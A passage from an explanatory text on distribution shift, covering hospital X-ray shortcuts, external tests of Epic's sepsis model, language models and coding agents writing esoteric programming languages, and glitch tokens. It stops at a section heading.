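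The network trained on both hospitals' images had an AUC of 0.931 on the combined test set, but only 0.733 on the NIH part and 0.805 on the Mount Sinai part. The combined score is higher because it includes pairs of patients from different hospitals. The labels marked pneumonia in 34.2% of Mount Sinai's images and 1.2% of NIH's. If one image with pneumonia and one without are drawn at random from the combined test set, the first comes from Mount Sinai and the second from NIH nearly three quarters of the time. Ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image gets all those pairs right. In about another quarter of pairs, both images come from the same hospital, and this ranking is right half the time. A method that ignores the lungs would therefore have an AUC of about 0.86, and Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for this method.

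A network can use this ranking only if it can identify the hospital from the image. Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to do that, and it was right for 99.95% of NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai images. One clue was the metal marker that technicians place in the corner of the image to show left and right. But when the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of about 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty, so covering the markers would not have solved the problem. Differences in scanning or image compression may have left traces throughout the image.

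### How a shortcut lowers the training loss and then fails

A shortcut is a pattern that occurs with the right answer in the training data but isn't a sign of what the model is supposed to detect. To test whether networks used the hospital as a shortcut, Zech and colleagues assembled five sets of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from NIH. In every set, 5% of patients had pneumonia, and only the split of those cases between the hospitals varied. In the most extreme set, 9.9% of Mount Sinai patients and 0.1% of NIH patients had pneumonia.

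With the same logarithmic loss as in language models, a network that has learned nothing does best on that set by giving every image a 5% chance of pneumonia, for an average loss of 0.199. If it learns only to tell the hospitals apart, it can give Mount Sinai images 9.9% and NIH images 0.1%. This shortcut lowers the loss to 0.165, a reduction of about a sixth, without using any information about lungs. It is also easy to learn, because almost every image contains traces of the hospital, while signs of pneumonia can be faint, especially after the researchers shrank the images to 224 by 224 pixels. The shortcut also improves results on a held-out test with the same mix of hospitals.

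The traces carry no such information at Indiana. If they raised or lowered every patient's score by the same amount, the ranking of patients, and therefore the AUC, would not change. But markers, scanners and settings can vary within a hospital, so some scores probably changed for reasons unrelated to disease. A network that has already lowered its loss by identifying the hospital may also learn less about lungs.

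The results fit this account. When pneumonia was equally common at both hospitals, the AUC was 0.739 on held-out patients from those hospitals and 0.732 at Indiana. In the most imbalanced set, it was 0.899 on the held-out patients and 0.641 at Indiana. When the imbalance was reversed, so that nearly all the pneumonia was at NIH, it was 0.849 on the held-out patients and 0.683 at Indiana. In both imbalanced sets, the gap is far too large to be chance. It is less certain that the shortcut also made the network perform worse at Indiana than the balanced network did, because Indiana had so few cases.

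The danger remains when a model is trained for a single hospital. A network identified whether Mount Sinai's portable X-rays came from the wards or the emergency department without error. The departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%). The researchers noticed the difference between the scanners only when they looked through the images by hand.

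Some shortcuts work at every hospital, so testing a model at other hospitals does not reveal them. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube into the chest, so a model meant to detect collapsed lungs can learn to detect the tube instead. It would do well in tests at any hospital that uses this treatment, but miss the untreated patients, who need the diagnosis most.

Some of the difference between the hospitals came from their labels rather than their patients. Mount Sinai's labels came from software that read the radiologists' reports and counted pneumonia as present even when the radiologist had only mentioned it as a possibility. NIH's labels were stricter. Different definitions of a disease caused even more trouble with sepsis.

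### The Epic sepsis model at Michigan

Epic Systems sells the electronic record software that more than half of American hospitals use. In 2018 it released a sepsis model built from 405,000 patient encounters. The model is a logistic regression. Every 15 minutes, it adds up weighted facts from the patient's record and turns the sum into a score. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) checked the model's scores from 38,455 hospitalisations at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 (7%) of them. The model's AUC was 0.63. At the alert threshold the hospital used, the model missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67%), although it raised alerts for 18% of all hospitalised patients. Only 12% of those alerts were for patients who developed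 sepsis, so staff would have had to examine about eight patients to find one case.

### Why the two figures differed

At least part of the gap arose because Epic's test was too easy. In Malcom's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, the study's senior researcher, Karandeep Singh, explains that Epic had counted sepsis as starting when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory work. The Michigan team instead used criteria close to those of the US public health and Medicare authorities, and removed scores that came after a clinician had acted.

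A later study at the same hospital found that the model's accuracy depended on how early its scores were taken. According to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), researchers used the scores of 77,000 patients and varied only the cutoff time. The model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time using scores from the whole stay, 62% using only scores from before patients met the criteria for sepsis, and 53% using only scores from before a doctor ordered a blood culture. The researchers think some of the model's inputs may reflect the doctors' own suspicions. This would be the same problem as with the chest tube, since doctors order cultures and antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, and a score that rises afterwards comes too late to help them.

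None of that drop comes from distribution shift, because the hospital, the patients and the model stayed the same. The 87% is above Epic's range, so counting late predictions could account for the whole gap between Epic's figure and Michigan's. Epic's own hospitals would have had the same problem if they had wanted early warnings.

The definition of sepsis also affects a model's measured performance. Epic had identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals and departments use differently. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, isolated this effect by running the newer version of Epic's model on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham hospitals in the Boston area. The same scores for the same patients gave an AUC of 0.85 under the public health authority's definition, 0.89 under the one common in research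 and 0.94 under one based on Medicare's. The AUC was highest under the Medicare-based definition even though the model had been trained on the research definition, so changing the definition can also improve measured performance. They also cite an outside test of the original model that used diagnosis codes and found an AUC of 0.83, the top of Epic's range.

A hospital that defines "sepsis" differently from the vendor that trained the model creates a form of concept shift, even if its patients are similar to those in the training data.

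Differences between hospitals' patients are ordinary distribution shift, and they mattered too. Malcom's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a comparison of nine hospitals in which the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, by Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), gives the AUC for each hospital. It was 0.54 and 0.56 at the two hospitals where about 12% of patients had sepsis, and 0.72 at the two with the lowest sepsis rates, 4.0% and 4.8%. Sepsis is probably harder to pick out among patients who are already very ill.

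Clinical routines can also differ between hospitals. If one hospital orders a blood culture for every fever and another only on strong suspicion of sepsis, an order signals a much lower chance of sepsis at the first hospital. Nobody has measured this cause of failure separately, so the evidence for it is weaker. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found that alerts in two Texas emergency departments gave staff a median warning of zero minutes. This could be because the score often followed the staff's actions, or because patients already had sepsis when they arrived.

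### Epic's reply

According to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic disputed the Michigan study, arguing that the researchers had picked a low threshold, suitable for a rapid response team that wants to check many patients. A higher threshold would give attending doctors and nurses fewer false alarms. Epic also argued that the researchers had left out the tuning each hospital needs to do before using the model, and pointed out that the model would probably have identified 183 patients who might otherwise have been missed.

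The argument about the threshold answers only part of the criticism. A hospital can raise the threshold to reduce alerts, but the model will then miss at least as many sepsis cases. At Michigan's threshold, which was within Epic's recommended range, it already missed two thirds. The AUC of 0.63 doesn't depend on the threshold. Flagging the 183 patients was a real benefit, because they had sepsis and had not received antibiotics in time. But the model raised alerts for 6,971 patients, or 38 for each of the 183. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much staff time an alert takes and how often it leads to earlier treatment.

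Epic also rejected the charge of secrecy. It told Fierce Healthcare (*Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*) that administrators could see the full formula and its inputs on their own systems, and that customers could find accuracy measurements on its website for users. A hospital could therefore see which inputs raised the score, but it could not calculate from the formula how well the score would rank its own patients. Singh said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong and that the two sides disagreed about the definition and timing of sepsis.

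### The revised model

In 2022 Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which combines many small decision trees instead of adding up weighted facts. Epic trained it on the research definition of sepsis and let hospitals retrain it on their own past patients. Patel and colleagues report that Epic recommends using at least 35,000 encounters for retraining.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested Epic's updated model on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, all of which had retrained it. The AUC ranged from 0.82 at Michigan to 0.92 at MetroHealth in Cleveland, while the original model scored between 0.65 and 0.84 there. Epic's own tests of the new version had given 0.83 to 0.86, so this time the vendor's figure was about right. When the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians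 showed signs of suspecting sepsis, the AUC fell slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90.

Dutta and colleagues found the same stability when they stopped counting at the first blood culture or intravenous antibiotic, at least under the research definition. But when they stopped at the first order for lactic acid, another test doctors use when they suspect sepsis, the AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75. The revised model depends much less on doctors' actions than its predecessor did, but it may still depend on them to some extent.

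It is unclear how much of the improvement comes from local retraining, because Epic also changed the algorithm and the definition at the same time. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the new version, without retraining it, on 31,951 hospitalisations at Tufts Medicine, near Boston. Its AUC of 0.86 is within the range of the four retrained systems. This suggests that retraining may not be the main reason for the improvement, although only a test of the retrained and unretrained versions on the same patients could confirm this.

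Tuttle and colleagues also showed that the usual way of calculating these AUCs overstates the model's performance. For patients who developed sepsis, they took the highest score from the eight hours before it began, and for other patients the highest score from the whole stay. False alarms more than eight hours before sepsis therefore don't count. Patients without sepsis also had a median stay of under five hours, against nearly seven days for those with it, so they had little time to produce a high score by chance. When the researchers instead checked every hour whether sepsis followed within the next eight hours, the AUC dropped to 0.62. The number of false alerts for every true one rose from 6 to 24.

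Which calculation is appropriate depends on how the model is used. A hospital that wants a list of patients to watch can use the first, while the second better fits the work of a nurse who has to respond to each alert. Other studies that scored individual predictions found higher figures, such as 0.75 to 0.85 for sepsis within 12 hours at the four retrained systems, but they calculated them differently.

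In August 2025, Epic counted more than 100 organisations still using the original model and 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals, using the new version.

### What a hospital has to measure itself

A hospital could see from Epic's range of 0.76 to 0.83 that the original model had ranked patients fairly well at three sites, under Epic's definition and timing. That was a good reason to try the model, but it was a poor basis for deciding how staff should respond to alerts, because the range didn't measure how many alerts they would receive, how many would be false, or whether any would arrive before a doctor had noticed the problem.

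Even a correct AUC leaves most of these questions unanswered. To catch 60% of sepsis cases with the revised model, Michigan would have needed to set the alert threshold at a score of 14, and Emory Healthcare in Atlanta at 37. A hospital that copied another's threshold could therefore miss many cases or give its staff too many alerts. The share of flagged patients who have sepsis also depends on how common sepsis is at the hospital. At Oregon Health & Science University, 6.4% of the encounters tested involved sepsis. A threshold that caught 60% of these cases also raised a false alarm for 12% of other patients, and 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. At a hospital with the same two rates, and possibly the same AUC, but where only 1.8% of encounters involve sepsis, about 8% of flagged patients would have it.

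A hospital also can't tell in advance which published figures will match its own results. Patel and colleagues pooled outside tests of several Epic models. The original sepsis model averaged 0.65, well below Epic's range, and a model that predicts death within a year averaged 0.76, compared with Epic's 0.89. But a model that predicts when patients will deteriorate averaged 0.79, almost identical to Epic's 0.80. Even so, results ranged from 0.72 to 0.85 across seven hospitals in a single study, so a figure that is accurate on average could still be wrong for an individual hospital.

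Patel and colleagues recommend that hospitals first run a model silently, recording its scores without showing them to staff. An alert that staff see can lead a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, which are part of the research definition of sepsis, so the alert can help create a case that is then counted as a correct prediction.

A silent test also has to be large, because sepsis is rare. If 3% of encounters involve sepsis, 1,000 encounters contain about 30 cases, and the hospital can estimate the share of them the model catches only to within about 18 percentage points. With 10,000 encounters and 300 cases, the margin is about 6 points. MetroHealth, which recorded 103,818 encounters in just over a year, could collect 10,000 encounters in about five weeks, while a small rural hospital might need a year or more.

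## Language models writing in rarely seen programming languages

In the hospital studies, researchers could say which hospitals a model's training data came from. Providers of language models disclose much less about their training text, so outsiders find it hard to test the warning about inputs unlike it. Researchers can test it indirectly by giving a model the same task in a programming language with a huge amount of public code and in one with hardly any, then checking automatically whether each program works.

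*EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) sets 80 short problems in Python, JavaScript and five esoteric languages, which people invent for fun or as a challenge and almost never use for real work. The problems range from repeating a line of text to finding the longest rising sequence in a list of numbers. Sharma and Chopra sorted them into four tiers of difficulty before testing any model. A program counted as a solution only if it produced exactly the right output on all six tests.

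The researchers could not inspect the models' training data, so as a proxy for how much of each language it contained, they counted the GitHub projects that owners had tagged with the language's name. The last column of the table gives the best result by any model with any prompting method.

| Language | How a program works | GitHub projects | Problems solved, of 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | ordinary commands, variables and functions | 684,596 | 80 |
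| JavaScript | ordinary commands, variables and functions | 648,084 | 80 |
| Brainfuck | eight one-character commands that act on a row of memory cells | 2,028 | 5 |
| Whitespace | instructions made of spaces, tabs and line breaks | 125 | 0 |
| Befunge-98 | one-character commands on a grid, which the program crosses in four directions | 86 | 9 |
| Unlambda | functions applied to other functions, with no variables | 25 | 1 |
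| Shakespeare | a play whose dialogue does the calculating | 11 | 2 |

### One task in Python and in Brainfuck

A Python program that repeats a line of text is

`print(input())`

and a Brainfuck program for the same task is

`,[.,]`

The first comma reads one character and stores its numerical code in a memory cell. The brackets form a loop that runs as long as the cell is not zero. Inside the loop, the full stop prints the character and the second comma reads the next one. When the input runs out, the comma stores a zero and the loop ends.

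Adding two numbers takes one short line in Python but is much harder in Brainfuck. A Brainfuck program reads the digits 5 and 7 as their character codes, 53 and 55, which add up to 108, the code for the letter l. To print 12, the program has to turn the characters into numbers, add them, split the sum into digits and turn each digit back into a character. A memory cell can't hold a number above 255, so the program has to spread larger numbers over several cells. Brainfuck also has no named variables, so the programmer must remember what each cell contains.

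### Scores without tools

Sharma and Chopra tested GPT-5.4, o4-mini, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3-235B and Kimi K2.5, without tools or web access. Every model received documentation for the language, roughly 80 to 140 lines long. They compared five ways of prompting:

- the documentation and the problem alone
- the same, plus three worked examples
- up to five rounds of revision, in which the model saw what its program had done on the tests
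- the same rounds, with a second model call to criticise the program in words
- the same rounds, with separate calls for planning, coding and criticism

In Python and JavaScript, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved every problem, while Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3-235B missed one in each language. In the esoteric languages, the best score was 11.2%, which GPT-5.4 reached in Befunge-98 with plain revision. The models solved only problems from the easiest tier in these languages. The feedback between rounds included the expected output for all six tests, so GPT-5.4 had the answers in its context when it reached its score.

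Sharma and Chopra report that three worked examples raised scores by 0.8 percentage points on average. The scores they print for each model and language give a smaller gain of 0.25 points, from 26 solutions in 2,000 attempts without the examples to 31 in 2,000 with them. They drew the examples from the benchmark's own 80 problems, so a model could have gained up to 3.8 points just by copying. Allowing eight attempts at each Befunge-98 problem instead of one raised GPT-5.4's score only from 5.0% to 8.8%, so bad luck on single attempts doesn't explain the low scores.

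GPT-5.4's programs failed in different ways depending on the language. In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, most were valid code but often produced the wrong output. In Whitespace, Unlambda and Shakespeare, 70% to 100% failed before they could start.

The zero for Whitespace needs some caution because Sharma and Chopra give conflicting accounts of their interpreter (the software that runs the code). In one appendix, they state the language's usual rule, that the interpreter skips visible characters, but in another they write that theirs rejects any program containing them. Models tended to surround their programs with visible text, such as an English introduction. Even under the usual rule, the interpreter would read the spaces in that text as instructions. But if it rejects visible characters, the models may have failed partly because of a rule stricter than the language's own.

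### Unfamiliar or just hard

Sharma and Chopra attribute the low scores to the models leaving their training distribution. The Python results rule out another explanation, that the problems are too hard. But the five languages are awkward by design as well as rare, so their difficulty may also lower the scores. Someone who had read a lot of Brainfuck would still have to keep track of its memory cells.

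They answer this objection in an appendix, with evidence that difficulty alone does not push scores down to single digits. Google DeepMind's systems solved four of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, and its AlphaEvolve found a faster way to multiply certain matrices. Models also remain accurate in mainstream languages with less public code than Python, such as Rust. In a study of mathematical formulas, accuracy fell gradually as they became more deeply nested, whereas in the esoteric languages it dropped to zero above the easiest tier.

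The objection is that a model trained on as much Brainfuck as Python might still write bad Brainfuck. The mathematical results don't rule this out. They show that models can solve hard problems in a familiar notation, which the Python scores had already shown on a smaller scale. Rust is a closer comparison, but its designers meant it for practical work, so it is easier to write than Brainfuck as well as more common.

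The sudden drop is weak evidence too, because a pass-or-fail test can make a gradual decline look sudden. Suppose a model gets each step of a program right 95% of the time. A 10-step program then works about 60% of the time, and a 100-step program about 0.6% of the time. Programs in these languages need far more steps than their Python equivalents, so a modest error rate per step could produce the zeros.

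Among these five languages, scores don't fall as public code becomes rarer, as they should if scarcity were the main cause. Befunge-98 had the best score with 86 projects, ahead of Brainfuck with nearly 24 times as many, and Whitespace came last although it has more projects than Befunge-98. The rank correlation between projects and best scores is 0.1, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Five languages are too few to settle the question, but these results don't support a simple link between scarcity and low scores. Despite the project counts, Sharma and Chopra class Befunge-98 among the better represented languages and Whitespace among the scarcer ones.

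The paper is also less firm about the cause than its headline suggests. The main text calls the deliberately strange syntax the more important of two causes, while the appendix treats scarce training data as the main one. The paper concedes that proving the cause would take a controlled experiment, such as training models on different amounts of an invented mini-language of fixed complexity. Adding a language with Python's structure but new keywords would also help, because it would be unfamiliar without being hard.

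An earlier study, *In-Context Learning for Esoteric Programming Languages*, tested models on Pyth, a rare language derived from Python. Sharma and Chopra report that worked examples raised accuracy in that study from 16.7% to 30.8%. Both figures are well above any score in the five languages that Sharma and Chopra tested. Accuracy therefore probably depends on how closely a language resembles common ones, as well as on how much code exists in it.

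The problem affects specialised languages that engineers use in particular fields, as well as joke languages. *DSL-Bench* (2026) tested models on these specialised languages. Differences between the languages accounted for 77% of the variation in how often programs did their task correctly, while differences between the models accounted for 8%. Many programs had valid syntax but did the wrong thing. A firm whose product generates code in such a language therefore learns little from a model's general coding score.

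To check that the problems in esoteric languages were feasible, one author solved most of them using the same documentation as the models. But the author could run and correct each program as often as necessary, while the models had at most five revisions.

### The same problems with tools

In *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026) gave that freedom to coding agents, which are language models inside software that lets them edit files, run commands and act on the results until the task is done. The researchers used four of the languages and left out Unlambda because its interpreter was too slow.

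For each language, each agent worked through the 80 problems in a single session. It could test its programs as often as it liked and reuse its files from earlier problems. It had three submissions per problem, and after each one it learned only how many of the six hidden tests it had passed. The table shows the percentage of problems each agent solved and its score on SWE-bench Verified, a standard test that uses real bugs in Python projects.

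| Agent's model | Whitespace | Shakespeare | Befunge-98 | Brainfuck | Average | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98.8 | 99.7 | 78.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 87.5 | 80.0 | 80.0 | 86.9 | 79.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | 70.0 | 80.0 | 15.0 | 66.3 | 79.2 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 88.8 | 21.3 | 13.8 | 6.3 | 32.5 | 73.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81.3 | 7.5 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 24.7 | 73.3 |
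| Kimi K2.5 | 31.3 | 2.5 | 6.3 | 5.0 | 11.3 | 76.8 |

GPT-5.4 solved 319 of the 320 problems. In the earlier study, its best results in the same four languages totaled 16. Two repeat sessions in each language gave almost identical scores. In March 2026, the highest score in any of the languages on Sharma and Chopra's project page for *EsoLang-Bench* was 13.8%, achieved in Brainfuck by OpenAI's agent Codex. By June, Codex with GPT-5.4 had reached 98.8%, though under different test conditions.

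These results suggest that the difficulty of writing in these languages contributed greatly to the earlier failures. GPT-5.4 went from 0% to 100% in Whitespace without additional training on it, so a shortage of Whitespace code cannot by itself have made the problems unsolvable for the model. Brainfuck has the most public code of the four languages, yet five of the six agents had their lowest or joint lowest score in it.

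As with the spam filter tested only on office mail, results on familiar inputs can be a poor guide to results on unfamiliar ones. In the last two columns, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.4 were 1.4 points apart on familiar Python projects but 88 points apart in the esoteric languages.

The strongest agents often avoided writing the unfamiliar language directly. On the problem of adding two numbers, Opus 4.6 first wrote 1,884 characters of Brainfuck by hand, and the program failed. It then wrote a Python program that generates Brainfuck. The Python code named each memory cell, tracked the current position and contained routines for copying, comparing and adding. It produced 24,500 characters of Brainfuck, which passed all six tests. Opus reused the routines for later problems. For Whitespace, it built a similar generator before attempting the first problem.

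Sharma and colleagues then banned such generators. In Brainfuck, GPT-5.4 fell from 79 solved problems to 29, and Opus 4.6 from 64 to 27. Scores in Befunge-98 also fell sharply. But the researchers enforced the ban by removing the agents' access to the command line, so some of the drop may have come from losing its other uses, such as running test scripts. Python was not essential. When the agents had to write their generators in JavaScript or Rust, GPT-5.4 solved 77 and 79 problems respectively, and Opus solved 63 and 55.

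Written advice did little for weaker agents. Sonnet 4.6 solved 12 Brainfuck problems with or without instructions based on Opus's approach. When the researchers also supplied working Python routines, without solutions to any problem, it solved 64, as many as Opus. GPT-5.4 mini went from 5 to 8 with the instructions and to 53 with the routines. Haiku 4.5 never solved more than 7. More chances to test programs didn't help Haiku either, while Opus improved with each increase.

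GPT-5.4 scores so close to the maximum in these four languages that later models have almost no room to improve. Sharma and Chopra planned to refresh their benchmark every six months from November 1, 2026, with at least 40 new private problems each time.

### A component's limit and a system's limit

GPT-5.4 solved at most 5 Brainfuck problems without tools and 79 as part of an agent. In the agent, the model mostly wrote Python, which is common in its training data, and an ordinary program turned the result into Brainfuck. The system's designers had given the model a way to replace an unfamiliar task with a familiar one. The agent's success does not refute the providers' warning, because the warning is about the model as a component.

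GPT-5.4's measured limit also depends on how researchers test it. When researchers banned generators, it still solved 29 Brainfuck problems, nearly six times as many as the 5 it solved in the first study, probably because it had more attempts and could build on its earlier work. The first study used a particular prompt and allowed at most five revisions. A developer who read its result as a fixed property of GPT-5.4 would have rejected a model that could do the job.

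Using a program to translate into Brainfuck depended on two conditions that many products don't meet. Brainfuck has exact rules, so the translation can be free of errors, and the interpreter shows within seconds whether the result works. A hospital has no comparable program to check within seconds whether a patient has pneumonia. If nothing checks the output, an agent can keep repeating a mistake without finding it.

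Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models*, make a general case for systems of this kind. They argue that a model cannot handle some inputs however it is adjusted. If a fact emerged after the model's training or exists only in a private document, practice on the questions will not supply it. They also include tasks that need exact computation, such as multiplying very long numbers. A search tool can find the missing facts, and a calculator can do the computation.

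The argument is strongest for missing facts. The evidence for a limit on exact computation comes largely from experiments with existing networks, and better training could shift that limit. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their formal result, that a model with outside resources can handle at least as much as the model alone, is true by construction. The result describes what a perfectly run system could do, and a real one can fall far short of that, as Haiku's scores show.

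The paper defines an agentic system as one that diagnoses how an input is unfamiliar, chooses between several responses, uses outside resources and checks the result, starting again if the check fails. The responses must include updating the model's parameters. The coding agents could not do this, so they met the definition only in part, but the best of them still solved nearly every task.

Outside programming, the hardest step is likely to be recognising that a task is unfamiliar. An agent writing Brainfuck can see from an error message or a wrong output that something is wrong. A fluent wrong answer to a legal question triggers no error message, so an agent that doesn't recognise the question as unfamiliar has no reason to look anything up.

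### Whether a language model has an outside

It is debatable whether Brainfuck was ever outside these models' training distribution, because its documentation and thousands of Brainfuck programs are on the web. In their second study, Sharma and colleagues call the languages rare in public code rather than outside the training distribution. Their estimates of rarity vary widely. Brainfuck is about 340 times rarer than Python by tagged projects, but about 100,000 times rarer by number of files in a large collection of public code. Neither count shows what a provider selected for training or how often it appeared in training.

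Wang and colleagues propose comparing an input with the data from each stage of training separately, because the remedy depends on the stage. If a coding request in an odd format differs only from the post-training data, the model has the knowledge it needs but may not follow the instruction. The remedy is then to rephrase the request rather than add facts. This makes the question of whether an input is out of distribution more precise, but outsiders still can't answer it without samples of the training data.

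Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, looked for signs of unfamiliarity inside the model. They agree that it is hard to find text that is certainly new to a large language model, so they began with a small one. They trained it only on simple stories without typing errors, which made any misspelled word new to it. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that describes the model's internal state at each token as a combination of a few features out of thousands. When every word contained a typo, the description needed nearly 30% more features. They combine two signs of unfamiliarity in one score:

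F(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² / s + Σ zᵢ log((1 − pᵢ) / pᵢ)

Here x is the model's internal state, x̂ is the autoencoder's reconstruction, and s is the median reconstruction error on the autoencoder's training data. The first term is large when the autoencoder reconstructs the state poorly. In the second term, zᵢ is the strength of feature i and pᵢ is the share of training examples on which that feature was active. A feature's weight is 4.6 if it was active on 1% of examples and zero if it was active on half, so rarely active features raise the score.

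Typos also make much larger models less accurate. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, misspelling 5% of the words in the questions lowered accuracy from 66.7% to 51.0% for Llama 3.1 8B, from 82.1% to 74.9% for GPT-4o mini, and from 91.3% to 86.5% for GPT-5-thinking-nano, even though most of GPT-5-thinking-nano's written reasoning suggested that it had detected the typos.

The web is full of typos, so these misspelled questions were hardly outside the training data in the ordinary sense. A common kind of input may still put the model into an unusual internal state. But a typo in a key term can also make a question ambiguous, which would lower anyone's score. GPT-4o mini's score fell 7 points when the share of misspelled words rose from 0% to 5%, but only 6 more when it rose from 5% to 75%. If the share of typos measured distance from the training data, we would expect the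 second, much larger increase to lower the score more.

The internal score is also limited in practice because computing it requires access to the model's internal states, which Suresh and colleagues had for Llama but not for OpenAI's models. Developers who use a closed model through an API lack this access too, so only the provider could offer a warning based on the score.

These approaches all estimate how far an input is from the training data, but that distance matters less if the model has learned a rule that also holds elsewhere. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) studied when models learn such rules. They trained small networks from scratch on sequences of three arbitrary tokens. In some sequences, the third token repeated the first (ABA), and in others the second (ABB). The network saw one complete sequence and then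 had to finish another with the same pattern. For instance, after "red blue blue", the correct continuation of "cat dog" is "dog".

To find out whether a network had learned the pattern itself, researchers changed its internal state to represent the example's third token as an A instead of a B, or the reverse. A network using the general rule should then switch to the answer the other pattern requires. The answer almost never switched with 200 training examples and always did with 100,000. It never switched with a vocabulary of 50 tokens, switched 5% of the time with 100, and nearly always switched with 500 or more. Training on ten patterns instead of two raised the rate for the 100-token vocabulary from 5% to 95%.

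Li and Webb also trained networks on data with a shortcut, like the traces that identified the hospital on chest X-rays. Each token appeared in only one of two roles, so a network could do well by memorising each token's role. They then swapped the roles in the test. Networks with a small vocabulary failed, while those with a larger one still answered correctly. Simpler kinds of network showed the same dependence on varied data, which suggests that the cause is the data rather than any special feature of language models.

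This fits the earlier example of the line and the parabola, where a model stayed accurate outside its training range only if its form matched the process behind the data. Varied examples can push a network towards such a form because memorising them all becomes harder than learning the rule. A language model trained on code in hundreds of languages may likewise have learned general ideas, such as loops and memory, that carry over to a new one. But Li and Webb's networks had seen all the tokens before and had at most ten patterns to learn, so their experiments are weak evidence about GPT-5.4. Whatever general ideas GPT-5.4 had learned were not enough for it to write Brainfuck directly from the documentation.

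Sharma and colleagues suggest inventing a new programming language for future tests. It would be absent from every model's training data on the day of its release, so there would be no doubt about earlier exposure. Some programs in the language would still be more familiar than others, because a new language with loops and variables resembles existing ones. Researchers would have to vary its resemblance to Python and its difficulty separately to find out which makes models fail.

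## Irrelevant text from tokens the model hardly saw in training

Some tokens in a language model's own vocabulary almost never appeared in its training data. In early 2023, Rumbelow and Watkins asked OpenAI's models to repeat short strings of text (*SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*). ChatGPT reliably repeated " SolidGoldMagikarp" (with the space in front) as "distribute", and " TheNitromeFan" as "182". A GPT-3 model trained to follow instructions gave evasive replies such as "I can't hear you", and answered "You're a jerk." when asked to repeat "StreamerBot". Each of these strings is a single token, and researchers call tokens that cause such behaviour "glitch tokens".

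### How a token misses its training

A tokenizer is the program that splits text into tokens and gives each one a number. Engineers build it before they train the model, usually by a method called byte-pair encoding. This method starts from single characters, finds the two neighbours that occur together most often in a body of text, and merges them into a new token. It repeats this until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size, which is 50,257 tokens in OpenAI's tokenizer for GPT-2 and GPT-3. In "hot hotel hotels", no pair is more common than h and o, so they become "ho". Then "ho" and "t" become "hot", and two more merges make "hotel" a token. Because the method merges by frequency, a string can get its own token even if that token isn't useful.

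Readers who commented on *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* traced several of the odd strings to usernames on r/counting, a Reddit forum whose members count upwards, one number per comment. The most active members had posted tens or hundreds of thousands of times, so their usernames would have been common in text scraped from Reddit. OpenAI then trained the models on a different, more carefully filtered collection, which probably left out comments containing nothing but a number. The usernames still had their own tokens, but the training text contained few examples of them.

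A model looks up a vector for each token, a list of numbers (768 in the smallest GPT-2), and computes from that rather than from the token's letters. These vectors start at random values. Training adjusts them to reduce the loss, which at each step depends only on the vectors of tokens in that step's text. If a token never appears, its vector stays close to where it started, apart from the slight shrinking that many training procedures apply to all parameters at every step. When a user types that token's string, the rest of the network has to compute from a vector it was not trained to use.

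Repeating the token is even harder, because the model also has to produce it. At each position in the training text, the algorithm raises the score of the correct next token in proportion to 1 − p and lowers the score of every other token in proportion to its own p, where p is the probability the model gave that token. If a token is never the correct one, training only lowers its score, and by the end its probability is close to zero in almost any context, including one where a user has just asked for it.

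This explains some of the strange answers. One commenter asked ChatGPT about a glitch token made of three Japanese characters, and it replied that the question lacked information. When he asked it to repeat the question, it wrote "What is?", as if the token had not been there. The answer "182" suggests that the model had seen " TheNitromeFan" a few times, surrounded by numbers, and had learned only that association. Nobody has shown why a meaningless vector should lead to the particular insults the model produced.

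Besides filtering, the merging procedure also causes this problem by creating tokens that serve mainly as intermediate steps toward longer ones. For example, one current tokenizer has the token "rastructure" because it needs it to build "Infrastructure". In ordinary text, the tokenizer nearly always merges "rastructure" into the longer token, so it rarely appears by itself in the model's training data, however common infrastructure is as a topic. This would happen even if engineers trained the tokenizer and the model on the same text.

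A glitch token is an unusually clear example of covariate shift, because the rule for repeating a string is the same for every string and only the input is unfamiliar. Glitch tokens also test the providers' warning better than Brainfuck does, because repeating a string is trivially easy.

### Counting under-trained tokens

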